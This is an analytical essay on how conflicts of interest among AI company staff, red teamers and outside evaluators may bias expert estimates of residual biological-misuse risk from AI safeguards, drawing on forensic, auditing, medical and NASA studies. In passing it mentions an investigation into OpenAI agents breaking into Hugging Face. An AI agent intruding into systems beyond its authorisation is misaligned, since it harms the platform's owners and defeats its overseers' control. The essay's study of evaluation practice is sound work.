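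Estimates can differ widely even when nobody has a conflict of interest. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and biorisk experts differed a hundredfold on the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen. If an employee gives a low figure and an outsider gives a high one, an analyst can't tell from the gap alone whether the employee's shares in the company influenced the estimate, and the outsider may be the one who is wrong.

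Builders' blind spots are a separate problem from conflicts of interest. A retired engineer who owns no shares and no longer cares about the safeguard's reputation may still overlook attacks she missed when she designed it. A company lawyer who owns shares has a conflict of interest but not this blind spot, because the lawyer didn't design the safeguard. The same may be true of testers who own shares but work on a separate team inside the company.

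### Which way each interest pushes

The table below shows the most likely effect of each interest on an estimate of residual uplift.

| Interest | Example | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and equity | An employee whose shares gain value if the model goes on sale | Lower |
| Having built the safeguard | The engineer who designed the classifiers | Lower |
| Future contracts or access | An evaluator who hopes to test the next model | Lower |
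| Funding | A nonprofit that lives on donations | Lower if the donors own shares in the developer, higher if they give because they fear AI |
| Job prospects | A tester who is applying to the developer | Lower, or higher if the hoped-for employer campaigns about AI risk |
| Rivalry | An expert with a stake in a competitor | Higher, unless bad news would hurt the whole industry |
| Public commitment | An author known for a strong view of AI risk | Towards the published view |

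Job prospects are easy to miss because the person doesn't yet work for the company. Bak-Coleman (2026), a researcher who has criticised AI evaluators' claims to independence, says in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that an evaluator on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman also gives an example involving rival AI companies. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator that works inside the company it assesses. The public announcements don't indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but if Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire has at least a mild conflict when it judges OpenAI.

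It can be hard to tell which way funding might bias an evaluator. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Donors with shares in Anthropic would lose money if an evaluation delayed a product. But people who donate to an organisation that looks for faults in AI systems may want it to find them.

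Any expert will have opinions about AI risk, and even a strong opinion is not a secondary interest. But a reputation that has come to depend on that opinion is one. The US Office of Research Integrity notes that nonfinancial conflicts, such as the pursuit of recognition, are found throughout academic research. For example, it would be embarrassing for an expert to estimate one serious attempt per century after warning for years that AI will soon cause a pandemic, or fifty a year after calling such warnings science fiction.

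One interest can also push two parameters in opposite directions. In the earlier example with ten attempts a year, the safeguard prevents 0.12 successful attacks and leaves a residual uplift of 0.03. A safeguard team that wants a bigger budget has reason to exaggerate both the danger and its own success. If the team raises the chance of success with an unprotected model from 2% to 3%, and the share of the added success that the safeguard removes from 80% to 90%, the safeguard appears to prevent

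$$10\times0.9\times(0.03-0.005)=0.225$$

attacks a year, nearly twice as many. The residual uplift falls only from 0.03 to 0.025, so an analyst who looked at that figure alone would hardly notice the exaggeration.

### No shares for red teamers, no rule for experts

The National Academies committee judges the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm could follow. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, how long and close the relationship has been, and how much discretion the person has. The potential harm depends on the importance of the primary interest, how far the consequences would reach, and how accountable the person is to others. The stakes are high for everyone who judges a safeguard against mass casualties, so panel members differ mainly in the size of their interest and their freedom to act on it.

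In Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, red teamers cannot own equity and have financial incentives to find weaknesses. Contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and outside participants in a bounty programme earn money only by getting harmful requests answered. The developer drops contractors who perform much worse than the rest. The separate team that tests account bans must likewise be properly motivated.

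The paper sets no such conditions for the threat model experts, either in its main argument or in its six appendices. Yet the argument relies on expert judgement in seven places. Besides supplying the parameters, experts decide whether the harmful requests are representative, how many answers a day would help a novice, and whether the model's assumptions are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to keep the test requests from the team that builds the safeguards. That rule stops the builders from tuning their work to the test, but it doesn't exclude an expert who owns shares in the developer.

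Red teamers may warrant stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the experts who give estimates. If a red teamer eases off, nobody can see the jailbreak she didn't look for, whereas an expert has to state a figure and can give reasons that others may challenge. Clymer and colleagues also ask the experts for conservative estimates.

Experts who estimate the number of attempts have far more discretion than the red team. The red team's hours are logged, while hardly any data constrain the experts' estimates. The reviewers of Righetti's model gave a hundredfold range for the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker. With so much uncertainty, an expert who owned shares could cut her estimate to a third, and her colleagues would probably still find it reasonable. That would also cut the estimated risk to a third, however hard the red team worked. A ban on equity therefore matters at least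 as much for these experts as for the red team.

### Six hard cases

A former employee who kept shares has a conflict, perhaps a worse one than a new recruit who hasn't received any. The committee would compare the value of the shares with a typical income in the profession. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including one held through a spouse, from evaluating that developer's systems, so it would exclude the former employee. Someone who left last month and sold everything has no investment to protect, but may still have close friends at the company and take pride in the safeguard.

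A red teamer who is paid for each flaw has a secondary interest that mostly serves the primary one. This arrangement appears to break a common rule that evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, sets out this rule for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) does the same for an evaluator that charges the companies it evaluates.

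The bonuses that Clymer and colleagues recommend would break such a rule if it covered red teamers. But these bonuses reward red teamers for attacking as hard as possible, and someone else scores the result. Evaluators decide the verdict, so they should have no financial stake in it. A red teamer on a bonus shouldn't help write the marking scheme, because generous marks for partial answers would increase their pay. Bounties can also distort the result in the developer's favour. If flaws become so rare that testers seldom earn anything, the best testers may leave, and the safeguard will look stronger than it is.

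An academic whose laboratory has a grant from the developer also has a conflict, though usually a milder one than that of a colleague who earns consulting fees. The committee worries less about money that goes to an institution, especially if the institution reviews the contract and protects the right to publish. It worries more about funding that continues for years, particularly a grant due for renewal just after the panel meets.

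A biosecurity specialist whose field gets more money when the public is more afraid has an incentive to give high estimates of risk. One estimate on one panel will hardly change a national budget, so the personal gain is small and remote. However, every biosecurity specialist on the panel may share the incentive, and averaging their answers would cancel individual errors but not a shared bias towards higher risk. An analyst could look for people with the same knowledge and a different source of income, such as hospital microbiologists. The incentive alone does not show that the specialists are wrong, and their high forecasts in the Active Site survey do not prove self-interest.

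A government tester with no financial interest may still depend on the company's goodwill, and a tester who fears losing access to the next model has a reason to phrase criticism gently. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI couldn't properly test whether the final version of OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, and points out that companies have no obligation to listen to such testers. This shows how much the company controls, but not that UK AISI softened a finding.

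A tester's need to keep access to models is partly what the National Academies committee calls a conflict of obligation, a conflict between two legitimate duties. The public benefits now if the tester reports a weakness bluntly, and later if the tester keeps access to future models. This becomes a conflict of interest to the extent that the tester's budget and prestige also depend on access. The estimate may be too low in either case.

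Private evaluators are in a similar position. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR gave Anthropic the right to redact non-public information from METR's October 2026 assessment, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and that it stands by its conclusions. Leaving out comparisons doesn't make any single finding false, but someone choosing between two companies' safeguards would want those comparisons.

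A forecaster hired by the developer has a conflict of interest even if the fee doesn't depend on the forecast, because a forecast the developer likes may lead to more work. Forecasters also want to protect their reputation for accuracy, which gives them a strong incentive to be accurate when the answer will soon be known. That incentive is much weaker when they estimate how many people would attempt a biological attack, because nobody will ever be able to show that their estimate was too low.

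### The 2026 dispute over independent evaluators

In September 2026, people began to argue publicly about whether the organisations that test AI models are independent. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, for Axios, that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing safety groups were too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk.

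One example comes from an investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, and a spokesperson said that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. If nobody expected the appointment during the investigation, it couldn't have influenced the work. On its website, METR says it also can't accept donations from those companies' employees, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from AI companies are well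 suited to evaluating models. Their expertise is a good reason to consult them, but they still have a conflict of interest.

In an open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum calls on AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. At a minimum, a company should not own or govern its evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and evaluators should disclose and reduce any remaining conflicts.

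Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asked in November whether the Forum's members were independent. He described billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspect oil companies. One of his examples is the head of Guidelight, who had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, worked for a charitable funder and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. That institute ran the surveys of superforecasters and biosecurity experts, so his criticism also applies to people who collect estimates about AI risk.

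He says his concern is structure and public trust, not individuals' intentions. That fits the medical definition well, and it means evaluators can't fully answer him by saying that a particular person has sold their shares. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. People from the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, the Forum's written standard for independent evaluations, but he found large gaps in its rules.

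A connection alone doesn't show how severe a conflict of interest is. A donation that passes from an investor through a charity to an evaluator is a weaker tie than shares the evaluator owns. The organisations also differ in what funding they accept. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, while Transluce received 38% of its revenue from employees of two of them. Apollo Research asks the companies it evaluates for a market-rate fee but refuses separate grants or investments from them. Each of these policies leaves the organisation somewhat dependent on donors, paying clients or free access to models, and reasonable people could rank the policies differently.

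Critics have complained that METR has ties both to AI companies and to a movement worried about AI catastrophe. Ties to companies would tend to make an evaluator understate the danger, while ties to the movement would tend to make it overstate the danger. An analyst can't assume that these pressures cancel out, because they may affect different parameters. For example, a panel member with both kinds of tie could overestimate both the number of attempts and the safeguard's effectiveness.

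## How far affiliation shifts expert estimates

An employee who owns shares in the developer might give an estimate that leans in the developer's favour, but the shares don't show whether it does, or by how much. The usual case for distrusting a developer's own experts runs like this:

1. They gain from a favourable number.
2. Most parameters of a safeguard leave wide room for judgement.
3. They rarely find out that an estimate was wrong, so feedback doesn't correct them.
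4. Their estimates will therefore lean towards low risk.

An expert could have a reason to shade a number, and the room to do it, and still answer honestly. The argument that affiliation shifts estimates therefore also depends on motivated reasoning being strong enough to matter among professionals who are trying to be accurate. Psychologists have tested this in experiments on courtroom experts, auditors and people role-playing the two sides of a deal or a lawsuit.

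### The same files, scored for opposite sides

The cleanest test comes from American courts, where each side hires its own experts. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from their case files, and misled them about who was paying. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, experts from 15 states took free training in two standard tests and came back three weeks later to score files at $100 each. A retired lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. Everyone then scored the same three main files. Only four people guessed that the case was invented.

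One of the tests was the Psychopathy Checklist, which is scored out of 40. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, to mimic opposing experts at a trial. In 29% of the pairings, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary scoring error would produce less than 3% of the time.

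The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. So the two groups' scores overlapped a good deal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* quotes Murrie's view that most people in this work try to be objective, and adds that not every expert showed bias.

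The experts' scores on the other test, the Static-99, differed in the same direction but by less. That test leaves the scorer less discretion, so the result supports the premise that affiliation shifts estimates more when experts have more room for judgement. It also suggests that affiliation bias is a greater concern for estimates of the number of attempts than for the red team's logged hours.

Suppose, for illustration, that affiliation always shifts an expert's estimate by 0.85 of the standard deviation among experts. If estimates of evasion cost have a standard deviation of 10%, the shift is under 9%. If estimates of yearly attempts have a standard deviation of a factor of three, the shift is a factor of $3^{0.85}\approx2.5$.

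The size of this effect is hard to apply to employees estimating how well their company's AI safeguards work. The experiment had no neutral group, so it measured the gap between experts on opposing sides. An employee's estimate is probably closer to an independent expert's than to an opponent's, so the effect could be smaller for employees. It could also be larger, because years at a company create a stronger tie than 15 minutes with a lawyer.

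Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge a statement in a child abuse case. Each worked for the defence, for the accessory prosecution (which represents the victim in German courts) or for the court. Their ratings of the statement's credibility did not differ significantly, though the sample could easily have missed a small effect. But participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement more than those working for the accessory prosecution. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier team that biased people's judgements by giving them letters from the two sides, and another that tried the same method without success.

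If insiders' estimates are sound but their choice of evidence is slanted, an analyst can't detect the slant by comparing estimates. In the IDEA protocol, panel members discuss their reasons before they give second estimates, so one member's slanted evidence can shift the others' estimates.

Outside experiments, experts also choose which side to work for. For *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was in force. Eighteen would take death penalty cases for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, those 18 averaged 2.0, while the 140 who would work for anyone averaged 3.3.

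People who think safeguards are hopeless may turn down jobs building them, while people who fear misuse may seek those jobs out. If insiders gave lower estimates of risk than outsiders, an analyst couldn't tell whether the job had changed their minds or their views had led them to the job.

### Leaning without being paid to

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's estimates are biased even when they don't profit from the bias. This matters because insiders don't always gain from a favourable number. An engineer on a fixed salary may gain nothing either way, and a safeguard team that wants a bigger budget may prefer an alarming number.

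In one experiment, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the others 21%. When the auditors worked out the right figures themselves, their answers differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

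The next experiment put members of the public into groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients openly. The experimenters then told each agent to give them an impartial valuation in private, and offered a bonus for coming within $3 million of the figure set by a panel of eight professors. The panel valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

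Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned a share of their client's gains, and some had to hope that the client would reward them with future business. These arrangements made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. The experiment suggests that having a side can be enough to bias an estimate, so an employee who sells her shares may still favor her employer. It doesn't show that money has no effect, since it had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, and they stood to earn only a few dollars, while an employee's shares may be worth years of salary.

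The agents knew their role had affected their valuations but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuation by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of a $7.8 million gap. In another experiment, where every agent earned a flat fee, 57% bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and 25% were right. If safeguard engineers are like these agents, asking them to allow for their own bias would correct only a small part of it.

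The order of the tasks also matters here. The agents had argued for their client before anyone asked what they really thought. Similarly, a safeguard engineer who joins a panel has often spent months defending the safeguard to managers and customers. A confidential questionnaire removes the pressure to please them, but it may not undo the effect of repeatedly arguing for the safeguard.

People also lean toward their own side when they predict a fact. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of people took the two sides of a lawsuit, read identical documents and predicted what a judge had awarded. On average, plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as defendants'. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a version with 98 business students and a $100,000 claim over a collision between a motorcycle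 and a car. The students earned money or marks for an accurate prediction, but among the 26 pairs who received no special instructions, plaintiffs still predicted $21,783 more than defendants, a large gap when the actual award was $30,560.

These students probably weren't lying. When other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap shrank to $4,676, which suggests that people normally overlook those weaknesses. In the group's earlier work, telling participants about the bias had no effect. They expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The forensic experts reacted similarly when they learned their results. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

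The original lawsuit experiment also varied when people learned which side they were on. Pairs who found out only after reading the documents settled more often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this in a computer laboratory and found the same pattern but a substantially smaller effect, so the early figures may overstate it. The direction of the effect is still relevant to safeguards, because an engineer knows which side she is on before she reads any red-team logs.

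All of these studies assigned people to sides at random, so they are good evidence that being on a side can shift a person's estimates, but poor evidence of how large the shift would be for a safeguard parameter. The plaintiffs could reasonably predict only amounts from $0 to $100,000, whereas estimates of yearly attempts have no such upper limit. The participants also all had the same documents, but real insiders know things that nobody else on the panel does.

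### Studies paid for by the manufacturer

In medical research, where companies have large sums at stake, studies sponsored by industry report favourable findings more often. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 studies with other funding reported that a product worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first finding and low for the second. The review found too few papers to tell whether sponsored studies reported harmful side effects differently.

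Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. A developer's report on a safeguard could pass similar checks and still favor the developer, for example if the testers left out a promising kind of attack or the summary made mixed results sound reassuring.

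This evidence is weaker than the experiments in one respect, because nobody assigned sponsors at random. Companies may pay mainly for studies of products they already have good reason to think will work. Comparing only industry-funded trials reduces this problem a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 such trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of those with at least one author from industry, and in 78.8% of the others. Companies may still put their own staff on the most promising trials, and doctors may cite successes more than failures.

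An increase of about a quarter in favourable results may understate how far affiliation shifts safeguard estimates, because clinical trials leave much less room for judgement than most safeguard parameters do. Of the 409 trials, 359 had a full protocol that outsiders could read, and all of them counted what happened to patients. Experts estimating how many people will try to start an epidemic have no such protocol to follow and no outcomes to count.

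### Engineers and managers at NASA

People who work for the same organisation can give very different estimates, so affiliation isn't the only influence. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the lower ones.

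The engineers' estimates were much closer to the actual failure rate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

That looks like a good reason to trust engineers and distrust executives, but the estimates for the main engines alone are less tidy.

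| Source of the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Feynman | At least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers had built the engines and knew them at least as well as anyone. They were also the most optimistic of the engineers, as motivated reasoning would predict, and put the risk 33 times lower than NASA's own engineers did. That doesn't show they were wrong. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, and the chance of that would have been only about 13% if the risk were 1.5 in 100 per flight. The independent engineer may therefore have been too pessimistic, although engineers also improved the engines after 1986. There were too few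 flights to tell whether the risk was closer to 1 in 300 or 1 in 10,000.

Feynman gathered some of these figures in informal interviews. Managers and engineers differed in what they knew as well as in what they wanted. He couldn't tell whether the managers believed their number, and wrote that they exaggerated reliability "for whatever purpose, be it for internal or external consumption". An analyst who gets a figure from an AI company's spokesperson faces the same uncertainty, and would learn more from someone who reads the company's ban records.

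The appendix also documents how people can bias an estimate without misstating any measurement, by changing what counts as a failure. America's aviation regulator treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA found cracks in many of the shuttle's blades, and some people argued that only a completely fractured blade should count, because inspectors would find the cracks in time. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that the argument might be correct, but asked how anyone knew that cracks always grew slowly enough. Similarly, a developer who stops counting partial answers as successful jailbreaks can make a safeguard appear harder to evade without strengthening it.

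### What insiders know, and what failure would cost them

One good argument for including insiders is that they know about weaknesses the company hasn't disclosed, which should make their estimates less favourable. Suppose the published tests suggest that a safeguard removes 90% of the added risk, but an engineer at the company knows that a classifier often fails on very long conversations. She might estimate 80%, and a panel that excluded her would be more independent but less accurate.

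Knowing about a weakness improves an expert's estimate only if she counts it as evidence that the system could fail. NASA officials knew before the Challenger flight that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed in a test, and officials took this as reassurance, calling it a safety factor of three. The designers had not expected any erosion, so Richard Feynman saw it as a sign that nobody understood what was happening.

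The other reply is that a public failure would hurt insiders most. They could lose their reputations, and the company could lose customers or face lawsuits. These risks give insiders a strong incentive to be accurate about anything that will come to light soon. If an engineer says that nobody will find a universal jailbreak for six months and someone posts one on the second day, her colleagues will remember her mistake. The premise that experts lack feedback is therefore mostly false for estimates of how hard safeguards are to evade.

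For the risk of a catastrophe it is true, and the invented example from earlier shows how true. Ten people a year attempt an attack, with a 0.5% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with an unprotected model. If the safeguard removes a share $s=0.8$ of the difference, there are 0.08 successful attacks a year in total. If it removes 0.95, there are 0.0575. Treating attacks as independent, the chance of a decade without any is

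$$e^{-0.8}\approx45\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad e^{-0.575}\approx56\%.$$

Ten years without an incident would therefore support the optimistic value only slightly more than the true one. An engineer who had overstated how well the safeguard works, and her employer, would probably never find out.

The auditors in the experiment by Moore and colleagues had unusually good reason to fear a scandal. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors working for the company and the outside auditors both rejected most of the accounts they saw, but those working for the company approved more. Fear of failure may make insiders stricter without making them as strict as outsiders.

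### Evidence from AI

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds. Even in a scenario with pragmatic mitigations, the panel gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, within five years. Some panel members may hold positions in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. Saeri and colleagues argue that keeping answers anonymous and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of those interests.

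Anonymity may well help members who worry about an employer's reaction. But the agents in the valuation experiment gave biased estimates even in private, and averaging doesn't remove a bias that several people share. If a fifth of a panel understates a probability by ten percentage points, that lowers the average by two points. Reporting only the average also prevents readers from checking whether this happened.

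Outside tests of a developer's safeguard could also provide evidence. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but that contradicts a developer only if the developer had said there were none. To measure bias, someone would have to record the developer's estimate of how hard the safeguard is to evade before the outside test began, then compare that estimate with the test result.

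Companies' reactions to bad news are easier to study. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked at 449 evaluation reports on frontier models by governments, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the company had published no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access. This might be because developers discount unwelcome findings, or because they fix problems quietly, perhaps to avoid advertising them to attackers. The figure covers only public responses, so it is weak evidence of what the companies' engineers would have estimated in private.

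Neither of these studies compares insiders' and outsiders' estimates of the same safeguard. To do that, researchers would have to give both groups the same question and evidence, and the insiders would need permission to share what they know. They would also need more people than most panels have. A study needs more than 20 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.85 standard deviations, the largest in the forensic experiment. It needs nearly 90 in each group for a difference half as large, and a company may not have 90 people who understand one safeguard. If insiders on a panel of 10 to 20 give much the same answers as everyone else, an analyst can't conclude from this that affiliation made no difference.

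For now, an analyst has to rely on evidence from other fields. That evidence makes it likely that affiliation biases estimates of parameters that leave a lot to judgement, but it gives no reliable figure for the size of the bias.

### What an optimistic value of s does

Whether a modest lean matters depends on the decision. In the example, suppose that the safeguard really removes 80% of the added risk and an engineer puts it at 95%. She needn't misreport any test to get there. She could simply prefer the evidence that few novices outlast a delay. Her estimate of the successful attacks that the safeguard prevents each year is

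$$10\times0.95\times0.015=0.1425$$

and the true figure is 0.12, so she is 19% too high. Someone deciding whether the safeguard is worth its cost would seldom change their mind over that.

Her optimism also wouldn't mislead someone choosing between two safeguards if she were equally optimistic about both. But it could if she had built one of them. Suppose her design removes 80% of the added risk and a rival design removes 90%. Her design leaves twice as much of that risk, but her estimate of 95% makes it look better than the rival.

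The residual uplift is another matter. The engineer's figure is

$$10\times0.05\times0.015=0.0075$$

extra successful attacks a year, and the true figure is 0.03. She has understated the remaining risk fourfold, and expects one extra attack every 133 years instead of every 33. If the company had decided to accept no more than one a century, her estimate would let it release a model whose risk is three times the limit.

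Biases in an expert's estimates of other parameters multiply with this one. Suppose an expert has no strong view about the safeguard but is slightly optimistic about everything. She understates the number of attempts, the added chance of success, the share of that added chance that remains with the safeguard in place, and the damage per attack by a factor of 1.4 each. Since $1.4^4\approx3.8$, she too understates the remaining harm almost fourfold, although none of her four answers would look odd to a colleague.

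An optimistic $s$ is harder to notice when the safeguard is stronger. In each row of the table below, the expert understates the residual uplift by a factor of four.

| True $s$ | Expert's $s$ | Overstatement of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 0.9875 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 0.9975 | 0.8% |

A colleague would probably object to the estimate in the top row. In the bottom row, the two experts would seem to agree that the safeguard stops at least 99% of the added risk, so they might see no reason to discuss it further.

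## Using insiders' knowledge without letting them set the number

An engineer who knows that a classifier fails on long conversations can correct a panel that has read only the published tests. She may also understate the remaining risk by a factor of four without noticing. If the analyst leaves her out, the panel won't hear about the failure, but if she takes part on the same terms as everyone else, the average will reflect her interest in the result as well as her knowledge.

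The problem is significant because most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to an article in Fortune (2026) about a proposed American law on independent AI audits. The people who could tell a panel how often a ban fails, or which weaknesses still lack a fix, mostly work for the company whose safeguard the panel is judging.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that outsiders can still reach their own conclusions from evidence a company supplies. Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of its risk report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is only one case, and the review concerned AI that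 speeds up AI research, not misuse.

### Exclusion and recusal

An organiser can exclude conflicted experts by setting a limit on ties to the developer and appointing nobody who exceeds it. Recusal is milder, because a member with a tie withdraws only from the questions that the tie affects.

Recusal suits committees that judge many products, since a doctor with shares in one drug company can sit out one vote. It works less well for a misuse model, which multiplies all its parameters into a single risk estimate. A shareholder who sits out the question on how much effort evasion takes can still lower that estimate by predicting few misuse attempts. She would have to withdraw from every question that affects the total, which amounts to excluding her.

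According to Bak-Coleman, when American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. The rule also covers ties to a competing manufacturer.

The main objection to excluding all insiders is that the panel loses their knowledge, and sending it more documents may not make up for that. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors with a million documents can get no more done than auditors with none, and that they mainly need access to people. He also argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A panel that excluded every insider would at least need to be able to question some of them.

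### Disclosure can make advice worse

Under disclosure, all members stay on the panel but declare their ties, and the other members and the readers decide how much to discount what they say. Disclosure takes little effort, and most professional rules require it. But it works only if people know how much to discount a member's advice and if declaring a tie doesn't change the advice that member gives.

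Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students guessed the value of jars of coins they had seen briefly from a distance. Advisers who had studied the jars up close sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned money when the guesses were accurate, and others when they were high. Half of the guessers with a conflicted adviser learned about the conflict.

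| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, so the guesses still went up, and these guessers earned less than those who didn't know about it. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, or may have done so to offset the discount they expected.

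An engineer on a panel has colleagues who can question her and a reputation to lose, so she may react less strongly than a student advising a stranger. The guessers' difficulty is more likely to apply to a panel, because a virologist who knows that a colleague owns shares still doesn't know whether to multiply that colleague's estimate of the remaining risk by 1.2 or by 4.

Disclosure may do more good before anyone joins the panel. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. An organiser might get a similar effect by announcing early that every member's ties will appear beside the results, although an engineer can't easily give up her job to sit on a panel.

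### Separate jobs for witnesses and judges

Seismologists separate the people who supply evidence from the people who weigh it. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States produced very different estimates for the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) investigated the discrepancy and concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997) that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical. Its guidelines, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since developed further, give each participant a defined role.

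| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents a set of data or a method, including its weaknesses, without taking sides |
| Proponent expert | Argues for a particular model and defends it against challenges |
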